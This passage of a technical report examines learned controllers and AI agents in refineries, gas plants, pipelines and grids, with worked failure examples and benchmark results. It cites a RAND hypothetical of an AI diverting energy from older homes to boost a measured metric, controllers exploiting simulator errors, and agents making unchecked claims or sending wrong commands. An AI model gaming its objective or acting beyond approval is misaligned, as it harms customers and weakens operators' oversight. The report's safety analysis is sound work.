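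Yokogawa reports that the unit now uses 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power. It also reports a steadier process and far less manual intervention, even as the weather changed. These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

The announcement omits the length of the comparison and the composition of the incoming gas. If the gas contained less hydrogen sulphide during the trial, the unit would have needed less amine regardless of the controller. "Amine usage" could mean either the amount in circulation or the amount the plant loses and has to replace. A cut in circulation would fit the savings in steam and pumping power.

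It is also unclear how the agents work together. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), said both that they complement one another and that they work independently. The difference could matter if one agent reduced the amine flow while another reduced the steam, and each change was safe only on its own.

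Aramco also uses AI for planning, which is further from direct control of equipment. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson* describes models that help the company plan which feedstocks its refineries should blend. Errors in these plans could still be expensive, but people have time to notice them.

### How the agents learn

The Fadhili agents use Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed from KDPP, an earlier method for robots. In *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020) used KDPP to control the water level in a training rig.

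In the rig, a pump lifts water into the highest of three tanks, and the water drains through the other two. The program controlled the valve that feeds the top tank and had to keep the bottom tank 30 per cent full. This is difficult because water takes time to reach the bottom tank, so by the time that tank is full enough, too much water may already be on its way.

Every two seconds, the program received six readings: the three levels, two flows and the position of the valve. It then closed the valve by 3 or 1 percentage points, left it alone, or opened it by 1 or 3. After each move it received a score:

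reward = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

The score is 3 when the level is exactly on target, 2 when it is ten points off, and 0 when the tank is empty. Chasing the next score alone would not work, because opening the valve pays off only later. The program therefore estimates a value for each situation, or state:

value of a state = highest expected (reward + γ × value of the next state)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Opening the valve when the tank is empty earns nothing at first, but leads to states with higher values. The program made 200 moves in each trial and then updated its estimates. The rig drained the tank before the next trial. Thirty trials took about four hours.

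With the first trained version, the level averaged 26.6 per cent and varied too much to count as stable. The researchers then gave it four sets of readings per move, taken half a second apart. This probably helped because a single reading cannot show whether the water is rising or falling. The new policy opened the valve wide and began closing it before the tank reached 30 per cent. The level settled in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a conventional controller.

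But the conventional controller was more accurate once it had settled, averaging a level of 29.96 per cent against 31.36 for the learned policy. Takami and colleagues had tuned the conventional controller with a 1942 method that often causes overshoot, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed.

Cui (2017) explains in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* why the method can learn from so few trials. Each update penalizes moving far from the previous policy, so a few misleading samples cannot overturn everything the program has learned. The "kernel" part estimates a new state's value from its similarity to states the program has already visited.

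The "factorial" part splits the choice of action into smaller choices. Ten valves with five possible moves each have nearly ten million combinations, but a program that could rate each valve separately would have only 50 options to rate. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a closely related algorithm on a simulated chemical plant. The algorithm learned to make more product and performed about as well as a leading model-based controller. That is a good result for a program without a model of the plant, but it doesn't justify replacing APC where APC already works.

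Before FKDPP controls a real plant, it trains in a simulator. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes how Yokogawa collects two years of plant data and uses deep learning to build the simulator off site. The finished model then runs on a separate computer linked to the plant's distributed control system. The paper also describes FKDPP as "constantly learning", which is hard to reconcile with installing a finished model. Plant operators would need to know whether the model keeps learning after installation, because tests done beforehand may not apply to a policy that later changes.

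Engineers also set boundaries during training. Gopalakrishnan says the program receives a growing penalty as it moves away from the desired result. The penalty teaches the program to avoid crossing a boundary but does not make crossing impossible. To prevent a crossing, the plant needs a separate limit in the control system that blocks any such move, whatever the program has learned.

### From typed-in values to direct control

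Yokogawa first used FKDPP to control real plant equipment at a factory in Yokkaichi, Japan, that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Neither the basic controllers nor APC could keep the column steady as the weather changed. Operators therefore set two valves by hand, which Gopalakrishnan recalls them doing every 10 to 15 minutes.

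The project began in August 2020 and moved from advisory to closed-loop mode in steps. After training in a simulator, the policy proposed valve positions and operators entered them into the control system by hand, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The companies also checked the policy against past and live data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Staff could therefore catch a bad proposal before the software was able to carry it out.

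In January 2022 the policy began moving the valves itself, and it did so for 35 days. The plant kept its interlocks, the fixed rules that block unsafe actions, and staff had a plan for an AI malfunction. One member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators later grew comfortable with it.

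Staff also say they had no worries about the trial, because they could always stop the AI and return to normal operation. On this column, normal operation meant a person adjusting two valves several times an hour, so the fallback will work only as long as each shift includes someone who can still do that.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted FKDPP after about a year of testing and was using 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. This comparison does not show how FKDPP would perform against APC on a column that APC can handle.

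Yokogawa also said that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and took this as a sign of robustness. But in a later history of the project, Yokogawa wrote that a new, more stable version of the model started up after that shutdown. The old model may still have worked well, and the engineers may simply have improved it, but the change of version makes the year of steady operation weaker evidence that an unchanged model can keep working after a plant is modified.

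### Closed-loop optimisers in refineries

A refinery owned by ENEOS itself uses a different system. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that AI has run a crude distillation unit at Kawasaki continuously since January 2024. The unit has 930 sensors, and the software adjusts 13 valves at once to control 24 key quantities. It also handles the switch from one crude oil to another, which upsets temperatures throughout the unit. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the system as in regular use there and on a butadiene unit. Both companies say it performs better than manual operation, but neither gives a figure.

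In many refineries, a learned model sits above APC instead of replacing it. If the model calculates that running a column slightly hotter would produce more petrol, it sends that target to APC, which works out how to reach it. A bad target can still waste energy or spoil a product, but APC keeps its planned moves within the limits engineers have set. A model that writes directly to the distributed control system bypasses APC's checks.

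Big West Oil's refinery in Utah, which processes about 36,000 barrels a day, uses a system that can connect either way. Its supplier, Imubit, and the refinery describe it in a joint article, *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (2025). Engineers build it in three stages:

1. They train models to estimate properties that the laboratory measures only occasionally.
2. They train a neural network on years of plant data to act as a simulator.
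3. A reinforcement-learning controller practises in that simulator, through hundreds of thousands of runs, until it can move the chosen controls profitably within the limits users have set.

Big West had compressed its old data in a way that hid relationships between signals, so it had to change how it stored data before the project could go ahead. Any such project also has difficulty with setpoints that nobody has ever changed, because the data contains no evidence of what a change would do.

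Big West first applied the AI to a debutaniser, a column that separates lighter products from petrol. The column was too small and often flooded, as liquid built up inside and spoiled the separation. Operators put stability ahead of throughput, but they had no consistent method, and results varied by operator. The AI continuously makes small changes to the heat at the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returning at the top. Big West and Imubit report 2 per cent more throughput. Operators at consoles that did not yet have the AI began to copy its approach of making several small adjustments at once.

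A second application controls the flash point of diesel, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite. The flash point must stay above a minimum, and the refinery used to keep it 5 to 10°F higher than necessary. With a better running estimate, operators cut the excess by about 4 to 5°F and could sell more of the material as diesel. With the smaller margin, however, an error of 5°F that would once have gone unnoticed could put a batch below the minimum.

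### Who can switch it off, and how often they do

Operators at Big West set the AI's constraints and targets, and can turn it off. For that reason, the joint article advises suppliers to build the deepest trust with operations staff. Senior operators checked the model's predictions, and Big West began with the debutaniser because people could easily understand what the AI was doing there. The article does not describe an advisory period before the AI took control.

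Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, also said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that plant staff must still monitor the process from the control room, as they do with APC.

These companies' accounts leave out how often operators switch the AI off, how often they override it, and how many shutdowns occur with and without it. Without these records, a reader can't tell how much of a reported saving the AI produced. Suppose a unit uses 100 tonnes of steam an hour in calm conditions and 120 during upsets, which take up a fifth of the year. Its average is 104. If operators run the AI only in calm conditions and it does nothing useful, the average with the AI on will be 100, which looks like a saving of nearly 4 per cent. Several reported gains are much larger than that, but companies should still publish the hours the AI was off along with the savings.

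### A coker where AI only advises

TotalEnergies took a more cautious approach at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The refinery's coker heats heavy leftover oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The coker's compressor runs on steam, and a dip in steam pressure can stop it and force the plant to burn off gas in a flare. In a pilot that began in October 2024, Honeywell software learned to predict these dips so that operators could cut steam to less important equipment in time.

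Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that the software predicted five dips, an average of 12 minutes ahead. By June 2026, warnings came 10 to 18 minutes ahead and operators had acted on at least two, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). The refinery's Thomas Klein said that accuracy had "increased by 85%", which does not mean that it reached 85 per cent. Neither article gives the number of false alarms or missed dips.

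The pilot's other predictions had mixed results. One model predicted the level in the large drums where coke collects, and was right 75 per cent of the time. TotalEnergies dropped it because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions the model did not cover. Another predicted when to clean coke out of the heater tubes, with about the same accuracy, and Klein thought it promising. It updates every two hours over a cycle of about a month, so staff have plenty of time to check a doubtful prediction.

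The pilot also gives operators guidance on more than 300 alarm points, based on past events and responses. TotalEnergies' experts approved this guidance before operators saw it. An extended evaluation was still under way in June 2026.

Generative AI has also generally been limited to an advisory role. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, Gopalakrishnan says companies can use it for recommendations, but "not yet for closed-loop control". The models that move valves at Fadhili are a different technology from the chatbots that summarise plant data.

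### How software finds a pipeline leak

A pipeline may run for hundreds of kilometres between places where anyone can see it. The simplest way to detect a leak from a control room is to compare what enters with what leaves, a method known as mass balance. For oil at a steady temperature, volumes will do:

unexplained loss = volume in − volume out − increase in volume stored

Take a pipe 100 kilometres long and half a metre across. In one hour, 1,000 cubic metres of oil enter and 990 leave. The missing 10 may still be in the pipe, because oil compresses slightly under pressure. If the average pressure rose by 5 bar during the hour, the pipe would hold about 6.5 cubic metres more, which leaves about 3.5 unexplained.

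That could be a leak or measurement error. If each meter is typically off by 0.2 per cent, the two together produce an error of nearly 3 cubic metres. Waiting a day makes a real leak easier to distinguish, because a leak of 3.5 cubic metres an hour adds up to 84 while random errors partly cancel out. But all of that will have spilled by then, and a meter that always reads 0.2 per cent too high would create a false loss of 48 cubic metres over the same day.

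A low alarm threshold therefore produces false alarms, and a high one allows more oil to escape. Gas leaks are even harder to detect. A rise in pressure from 60 to 65 bar increases the amount of gas in a pipe by about 8 per cent, so a small error in estimating the stored gas can hide a substantial leak.

More elaborate software simulates pressure and flow along the pipe and checks for differences between the simulation and the measurements. Another method detects the pressure wave that a sudden rupture sends in both directions. If the wave travels at one kilometre a second and reaches one sensor ten seconds before it reaches another 40 kilometres along the pipe, the rupture is 15 kilometres from the first. A slow leak through corroded steel may not produce a clear wave.

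These methods work without machine learning, though a learned model can help interpret the results, for example by recognising the patterns that pump starts, valve movements and faulty meters leave in the data. Such a model is hard to train because any one pipeline has few real leaks. Developers can simulate leaks or draw off oil through a valve as a test, but a real leak may look different from both.

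The usual output is an alarm, which a person has to interpret. A pocket of vapour in the line can produce an imbalance much like that of a leak. Confusion between the two delayed the response to the 2010 pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan.

Software could instead shut the line down as soon as the alarm sounds, but this carries its own risks. Oil in the example moves at about 1.4 metres a second, and stopping it abruptly would raise the pressure by roughly 12 bar. An automatic shutdown therefore has to stop pumps and close valves in a safe order, and a false alarm could strain the pipe needlessly.

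### Choosing pumps and compressors

Pumps push oil along a pipeline, and compressors do the same for gas. Running them steadily usually saves energy. On level ground, the pressure needed to overcome friction rises roughly with the square of the flow, so the power rises roughly with the cube of the flow. Pumping at 120 per cent of the average rate for half the day and 80 per cent for the other half moves the same amount of oil as a steady flow, but uses about 12 per cent more energy. Pumping faster at night could still cost less if electricity is much cheaper then.

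An optimiser uses these costs to choose which machines to run, and how hard, while keeping the pressure within limits. This is a conventional mathematical problem. Machine learning can improve the optimiser's inputs by forecasting demand for gas or estimating how efficient a worn compressor is. A separate controller protects each compressor from surge, a violent reversal of flow, and must act faster than an optimiser or a person can.

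Pipeline stations already hold pressure automatically, so a pipeline said to "run itself" may not use AI. It would be a stronger claim to say that a learned model starts pumps or changes compressor setpoints without approval. The refinery and gas-plant cases do not show whether any pipeline company allows this. Donepudi and colleagues list midstream assets, which include pipelines, among the uses of FKDPP still to be explored, but this does not establish what other suppliers and pipeline companies have done.

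## How can a model that advised well fail once its output moves equipment?

A model can give good advice for a year and then fail in closed-loop mode, even if nobody has changed it. While it only advises, operators decide how much of each recommendation to carry out and when, and they ignore proposals that look odd. Once its output goes straight to equipment, that filtering stops, and the model's actions start to affect the measurements it receives next.

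The evidence for the various ways this can go wrong is uneven, and the best field evidence comes from conventional software.

| What goes wrong | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late or excessive corrections make the process swing | Calculation from standard control theory | Argument |
| The model learns the wrong effect from data recorded under human control | Neural networks fitted to data from real buildings | Computer tests |
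| The optimiser picks options the model overrates, runs close to limits or ignores a cost | Statistics and worked examples | Argument |
| The model goes out of date | Warnings from government agencies | Argument |
| The controller uses stale measurements | Frozen meter readings in Europe, 2019 | Field, with a conventional controller |
| An attacker alters data, or a network delays it | Warnings from government agencies | Argument |
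| A language model invents facts or sends wrong commands | Question sets and simulated grids | Computer tests |
| Several controllers upset one system | An abstract model of a grid; Germany's solar disconnection rule | Simulation; a real rule whose worst effect engineers only calculated |

### Corrections that come too late

Consider the refinery furnace again. A program recommends changes in fuel to bring the outlet temperature back to its setpoint, but each reading reaches it one step late. If each change takes full effect within a step, the temperature follows this rule:

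next deviation = present deviation − g × previous deviation

Here g is the strength of the correction. At g = 1, each move cancels exactly the deviation in the old reading. If the furnace responds 20 per cent more strongly than the model predicts, a move intended to have g = 1 has g = 1.2.

Suppose the furnace has been 10 degrees too hot for two readings in a row. With g at 1.2, the next deviations are −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1 degrees. The program keeps correcting for a deviation that has already changed. The swings grow by about 10 per cent a step, and after eight steps the furnace is 26 degrees too cold.

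Now suppose the program only advises, and a cautious operator makes half of each recommended move. That reduces g to 0.6, and the deviations run 4, −2, −4.4, −3.2, −0.6, 1.4. The swings die away because the operator is damping the system, perhaps without knowing it. An engineer who looks at the records will see a steady furnace and may conclude that the operator's caution only wasted fuel. If the company then switches to closed-loop mode, it doubles the strength of the correction, and the furnace starts to swing.

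Caution helps in this way only if it makes the moves smaller, because delaying them makes the furnace less likely to settle. The furnace settles at any g below 2 if the reading is up to date, but g must stay below 1 if the reading is one step old, and below about 0.62 if it is two steps old. An operator who makes half of each move but waits an extra step leaves almost no margin.

Real furnaces respond more gradually than this, but the principle is undisputed, and control engineers routinely check for the problem. It is much less clear how often operators hide it during a trial of AI. The operators at Yokkaichi who typed in the learned policy's valve positions tested the loop fairly only if they entered every value in full and on time. If they rounded the values down or waited to see what happened, the trial revealed less than it seemed to. A record of each recommended move beside the move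 the operator made would show whether they did either.

CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. With one reading a minute, the furnace in the example would go from 10 degrees too hot to 26 degrees too cold in eight minutes.

### Data that operators have shaped

Most plant data comes from periods when competent people were in charge, and their corrections can mislead a model trained on it. For example, operators add cooling when a heat-producing chemical reactor runs hot. The records therefore show high cooling together with high temperatures, and a naive model may learn that cooling heats the reactor.

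Suppose some batches of feed react more strongly than others. For every degree a batch would overheat the reactor, the operator adds 2 percentage points of cooling, and each point lowers the temperature by 0.3 degrees. A batch that would have run 5 degrees hot gets 10 points of extra cooling, which removes 3 degrees, so the records show cooling up by 10 points and temperature up by 2 degrees. For a batch that would have run 10 degrees hot, they show increases of 20 points and 4 degrees. A model trained only on cooling and temperature will learn that each extra point of cooling *raises* the temperature by 0.2 degrees.

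While the operator keeps to the same habit, this model predicts the temperature exactly, but it fails when someone uses it to choose the cooling. To remove 2 degrees, it cuts cooling by 10 points, and the reactor ends up 5 degrees too hot. Its next output is a further cut of 25 points. Any operator would reject advice to cool a hot reactor less, but in closed-loop mode each cut makes the reactor hotter and leads to a larger cut, until a fixed limit or the shutdown system stops it.

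Measuring the strength of the feed would solve the problem, if the plant had an instrument for it. Engineers who build advanced process control (APC) avoid the problem by deliberately nudging each setpoint, so that the change in cooling does not depend on the temperature. Yokogawa and Imubit instead build their simulators from years of plant data. Neither company has reported a wrong sign, and the data may include enough cooling changes unrelated to temperature to reveal the true effect. But an accurate forecast of past data would not prove that there are enough of these changes.

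The clearest example comes from buildings. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary neural network to predict the temperature of a home. It fitted the training data better than the alternatives, yet it sometimes predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on. This happened because people heat their homes in winter and cool them in summer, so even several years of data contain almost no examples of heating in hot weather.

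Di Natale and colleagues also built a network with a separate part for heating and cooling, in which more heating can only raise the predicted temperature. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network on data held back from training, so an accuracy score would not have shown which of the two was fit to control a heating system.

Adding some physics to a network does not always fix the fault. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) modelled several rooms together, and both an ordinary network and one type of physics-informed network gave inconsistent responses to heating and cooling. A simple linear model got the size of the effects wrong but their direction right.

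*Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (2024) describes a direct test. At each moment in the data, the researchers replace the actual cooling with the maximum and check whether the predicted temperature rises, then set the cooling to zero and check whether it falls. Either result is physically wrong, and the model's score is the total size of these errors. Plant engineers could run a similar test on a model before connecting it to a valve.

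### Choosing the option that looks best

An optimiser can turn harmless errors into a consistent bias. Suppose ten plans for dispatching power stations would each save £10,000, and a model estimates each saving with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is £2,000. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the optimiser picks the plan with the highest one. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations, so the chosen plan's saving is overstated by about £3,100 on average. With 1,000 plans, the average overstatement would be about £6,500.

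If the plans are equally good, the company is only disappointed by the result, but if they differ, it may pass over a better plan for one whose value the model overestimates. The effect is more dangerous when the estimates concern physical limits. An optimiser searching for the cheapest plan that keeps a line within its rating will tend to choose plans whose flows the model underestimates, because those errors make cheap plans look safe.

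The bias is smaller when the plans' errors are correlated, because an error shared by every plan cannot make one of them look best. GridOptions also reduces it by retesting its chosen plans in a fuller simulator, which should expose some of the errors that led to their selection. In advisory mode, an operator may reduce the bias further by preferring a familiar plan or distrusting one that looks too good, whereas a closed-loop optimiser always picks the plan with the best estimate. A reinforcement-learning controller can acquire a similar bias during training, when it has many chances to find actions that its simulator wrongly rewards.

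Optimisers also tend to use up safety margins, because they treat unused margin as waste. Suppose a line is rated at 1,000 megawatts, and the error in estimating its flow has a standard deviation of 20 megawatts. If the control room aims for 950 megawatts, the real flow will exceed the rating about once in 160 times. If an optimiser aims for 980, the flow will exceed the rating about once in six times, even though the estimate is just as accurate.

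The incentive to use that room is strong. CSIS estimates that congestion on American transmission lines costs more than $20 billion a year, and AI tools that adjust line ratings to the weather can relieve some of it. But the margin in the old fixed ratings may also have covered problems unrelated to the weather, such as faulty meters and mistakes in the grid model. CSIS notes that the new tools can express a rating as a range of probabilities so that operators can judge the risk. Dispatch software that accepts only one number would lose that information.

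A goal can also leave something out. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can repair simulated grids so short of voltage support that the standard power-flow calculation has no solution. A repair succeeds if the calculation has a solution again, generators stay within their limits and every customer remains connected. The success criteria deliberately exclude voltages across the grid, which the paper reports separately. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a controller with the same goal could stop work while customers still had voltages outside the normal range. An operator who received the repair as advice could check the voltages on another screen before acting on it.

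RAND, an American research organisation, gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that diverts energy away from older, less efficient homes because this improves the grid's measured performance. The system might do so if nothing in its goal penalised the unfairness. Designers can account for such drawbacks once they think of them, as TenneT did by making GridOptions favour plans with little switching. Drawbacks that operators take for granted are easier to miss because nobody has had to write them down.

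### Models that go out of date

Model drift is a loss of accuracy as equipment or conditions change from those the model learned from. CISA and ASD's ACSC say it can begin when a plant changes its production process or when the model receives data unlike its training examples. Both happen routinely at a refinery as it switches crude oils and its equipment slowly gets dirty.

Closed-loop control can hide the early signs that a model no longer matches the equipment. Suppose a model learned that one extra tonne of steam an hour raises a column's temperature by 5 degrees. After a year of deposits in the heat exchanger, the same steam raises it by only 4. If the model only gives advice, operators may notice that its predictions are consistently too high. In closed-loop mode, a basic controller may make up the difference by opening the steam valve a little further each week. The temperature record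 looks normal until the valve is fully open and the controller can't add more steam.

Retraining on recent data may not solve the problem, because the model's own actions will have shaped that data. If the model never reduces the steam on a hot day, the data will contain no examples of what happens when it does.

### Measurements that freeze

In January 2019, the frequency of the continental European grid stayed slightly too low for almost two days. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, traces the problem to a broken communication link near the German-Austrian border.

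At 13:25 on 9 January, the link stopped carrying measurements from four power lines to TenneT's German control centre. The equipment sent a new value only when a measurement changed, so a failed link looked the same as a steady flow. The last values stayed in TenneT's load-frequency controller, which does much the same job as automatic generation control (AGC). The controller was meant to receive a main and a backup value for each line, but both were copies of a single measurement, so they always matched.

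A frozen reading distorts the calculation of area control error. If the reading stays at an export of 500 megawatts after the line's actual export has fallen to 100, the formula counts 400 megawatts that the area is not delivering. The controller then leaves the area short of power, and the rest of the grid has to make up the shortfall. In the real incident, the error reached 1,000 megawatts.

Staff elsewhere in Europe noticed the low frequency at about 10:00 the next morning but could not make sense of it, because the control errors for northern and southern Europe added up to a surplus, which should have raised the frequency. At 17:00 TenneT checked its controller's values, and they looked normal. At 23:00 its staff telephoned their neighbours to compare flows on the lines between them, which seemed to match. They did not compare the controller's inputs with measurements from another location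 until the following morning. They corrected the error at 09:37, 44 hours after it began.

On the evening of 10 January, the error coincided with the imbalance that often follows an hourly change in market schedules. Frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, and an automatic scheme in France cut about 1,700 megawatts of industrial demand. ENTSO-E (2019) announced that the security of supply had never been in danger. But according to its full report, the grid had almost exhausted its fastest reserves and could not have withstood another large disturbance without measures such as cutting off more demand.

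No learned model was involved, but one with the same inputs would have worked from the same false readings. Human approval of each action would have given little protection, because experienced staff looked at the controller's values and found nothing wrong. ENTSO-E later reported that operators had adopted better ways to detect frozen measurements and compare data.

### Tampering and delay

An attacker can produce the same kind of error on purpose. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that someone could alter a model, its software or its data so that it gives wrong results or bypasses safety measures. They add that collecting a plant's data in one place to train a model gives an attacker information useful for planning damage. An attacker still has to mislead an operator if the system is advisory, but in a closed-loop system a false reading may be enough to move a valve. The agencies present these as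 risks to manage and do not base them on a particular attack on a learned controller.

They also warn that hosting a system in the cloud may delay its data, and that timing matters more when AI takes an active part in control. In the furnace example, a correction strength of 0.8 is safe with readings one step old. If a slow connection adds another step, the same program makes the furnace's temperature swing more and more widely. A test on a computer inside the plant would not reveal this problem.

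### Invented facts and wrong commands

Language models can make a different kind of error by producing a plausible answer with no basis in the plant's data. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 questions about power systems, without a calculator, search or other tools. On average, the models answered 39.35 per cent of the questions correctly, and 21.75 per cent of those that asked which equipment was outside its limits.

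Those averages include several small models, so they are a poor guide to the leading ones. The best of the ten, GPT-5.4, scored 73.5 per cent overall and 62.5 per cent on the questions about limits. Failing to notice missing information was a common weakness across all ten. In the part of the test that covered this, the models answered 78 per cent of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 41 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

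Other questions contained a false premise. In one, a line is out of service and an unreliable report suggests that part of the grid has lost its connection. The model must say how much temporary generation that part needs. A model that accepts the report will calculate a remedy for a problem that does not exist. An engineer who reads the answer can check the network diagram, but an agent with permission to start generators might start them without checking.

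Chowdhury and colleagues found that access to a power-flow solver and a verified description of the network considerably improved the results. But tools also give the model new ways to fail. Mansutti and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 46 faulty cases in each of two simulated grids. The models generally made more successful repairs when they could test actions in the simulator and respond to the results than when they had to plan every action in advance. Teams of agents cost more than a single agent but did not consistently do better.

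The failed attempts included invalid actions, answers in the wrong format and cases that ran out of time. The benchmark's software rejects any action that changes more than one device or exceeds a device's range, but such a check would not stop a properly formatted command to the wrong transformer. The 40-minute time limit might suit a planning engineer, but the line in the earlier example could stand its overload for only 15 minutes. Mansutti and colleagues ran each combination of model, arrangement and case only once, so their results do not show whether a model that repaired a case would do so again.

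A model can have the right documents and still give a wrong answer. *PowerBench* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to analyse several together. Many failures came after the model had retrieved the evidence it needed. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) judges agents by whether their claims pass hidden engineering checks, because a convincing report can rest on a calculation that the agent never ran.

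Some results are more encouraging. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that assesses requests to connect new equipment to the grid. The agent made up no results in a small test, but it also made up none with its special safeguards switched off, so the test could not show whether they work. It was less successful at handling requests correctly, scoring 62.5 per cent on complete requests for new loads and 50 per cent on unusual cases.

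Small error rates also add up when an agent works through many steps, a risk that Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 67 per cent of the time. Agents can notice and correct some mistakes, but they cannot always reverse a physical action. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

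### Several controllers on one system

Two controllers that each work well alone can fail when they run together. In the furnace example, a program with a correction strength of 0.6 brings the temperature back to its target. If the refinery adds a second program that corrects the same deviation just as strongly, the total strength becomes 1.2 and the temperature swings grow. Neither supplier would find this fault by testing only its own product.

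Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues at RAND (2025) explored the problem on a larger scale in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They adapted an existing mathematical model of a grid in which some players run generators and choose how much power to produce, while others buy power for groups of customers and choose how much to consume. All players lose heavily if production and consumption do not match.

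At each step, the simulation picks one player at random to reconsider its choice, unless a communication failure has cut that player off. The player does not always take the best action. Instead:

chance of choosing an action ∝ exp(T × payoff from that action)

A higher value of T makes the best action more likely, but a bad one always remains possible.

The researchers then gave some players an advantage to represent AI. In the main experiment, players with AI could choose from every possible action, while the others could make only small changes to their current output or demand. The researchers increased the number of players with AI from one of each type to three, six, ten and twelve. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run, and measured the total benefit to all players.

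With only a few AI players, the grid's performance rose towards its best level and stayed there. As the number of AI players grew, performance rose faster, but more runs then fell to a much worse level. The fall began when a player with AI happened to make a large, bad move. The next player often could not correct it because they were of the wrong type, could make only small changes or made another mistake. Players without AI also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others to correct. Like the cautious furnace operator, they steadied the system by limiting the size of each move.

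The researchers also tried three other advantages: more frequent turns, fewer communication failures and a stronger tendency to pick the best action. None of these caused the same decline, and the grid was stable when they limited the AI players to small moves as well. The harm therefore came from the freedom to make large moves. With that limit, however, the grid settled below the best level it had reached with a few unrestricted AI players.

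This evidence is suggestive at most. The simulation contains no actual AI, and no line in it can overload or fail. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and they warn that other algorithms might behave differently. RAND's article for general readers describes simulations of "a working power grid" in which operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves. But the model only restricts how far the operators without AI can move, and doesn't represent understanding. A real AI system could consider thousands of options and still change its output gradually.

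Germany's solar panels are a more concrete case, although the automation was a single fixed rule. From 2005 and 2006, generators on the low-voltage network had to switch off immediately if frequency reached 50.2 hertz. That is a sensible response to surplus power for a single small generator. Solar was then a negligible part of the supply, so there was little reason to worry about all the panels switching off at once.

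By 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, around 70 per cent of it on the low-voltage network, according to Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, cites an estimate that about 9 gigawatts could switch off together on a sunny day. Döring puts the worst case at 14 gigawatts. The European grid kept reserves for a sudden loss of only 3 gigawatts. The rule could have turned a modest surplus into a shortage large enough to cause a widespread blackout, even if every inverter, the device that connects panels to the grid, worked as intended.

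That blackout was a calculated scenario and never happened. The rule and the equipment were real, and frequency in Germany reached 50.2 hertz during major disturbances in 2003 and 2006, but the country had far fewer panels then.

Correcting the rule took years. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from the German network technology forum FNN, counted about 315,000 installations to modify, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. Technicians would have to visit most of them, at 8,500 to 11,000 a month. Döring later put the number at about 400,000. pv Europe reports that the older systems above 10 kilowatts now switch off at different frequencies instead of all together. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. The ministry found a similar problem at low frequencies, where a fall to 49.5 hertz could disconnect 27 gigawatts of wind, biomass and other plants.

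German engineers could at least read the rule and add up the capacity it affected. Thousands of batteries running copies of one learned model might also respond to the same conditions at the same moment, but those conditions might not be written down anywhere. Testing a single battery would not reveal the problem, just as testing a single solar inverter would not have.

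## What do past accidents show about operators who depend on software?

Operators see most of their equipment through software, and official investigators have examined several accidents in which the information they saw was misleading or late. Four of the clearest cases involved conventional programs and fixed automation rather than learned models. They are still relevant to AI because a learned model would be added to the same system of sensors, programs and screens, and the same people would have to decide whether to believe it. The cases cannot show how often learned models fail, or which failures are unique to such models.

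### The thin public record on AI

No official investigation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to blame a learned controller for an accident or outage in a power grid, pipeline, gas plant or refinery. This is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because investigators study events that kill people, spill oil or cut off customers. If an operator switches off a model that has been wasting steam, the company probably records it only in its own log. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, and a company that reports an outage may blame a faulty valve or an operator's mistake without mentioning the model that sent the command.

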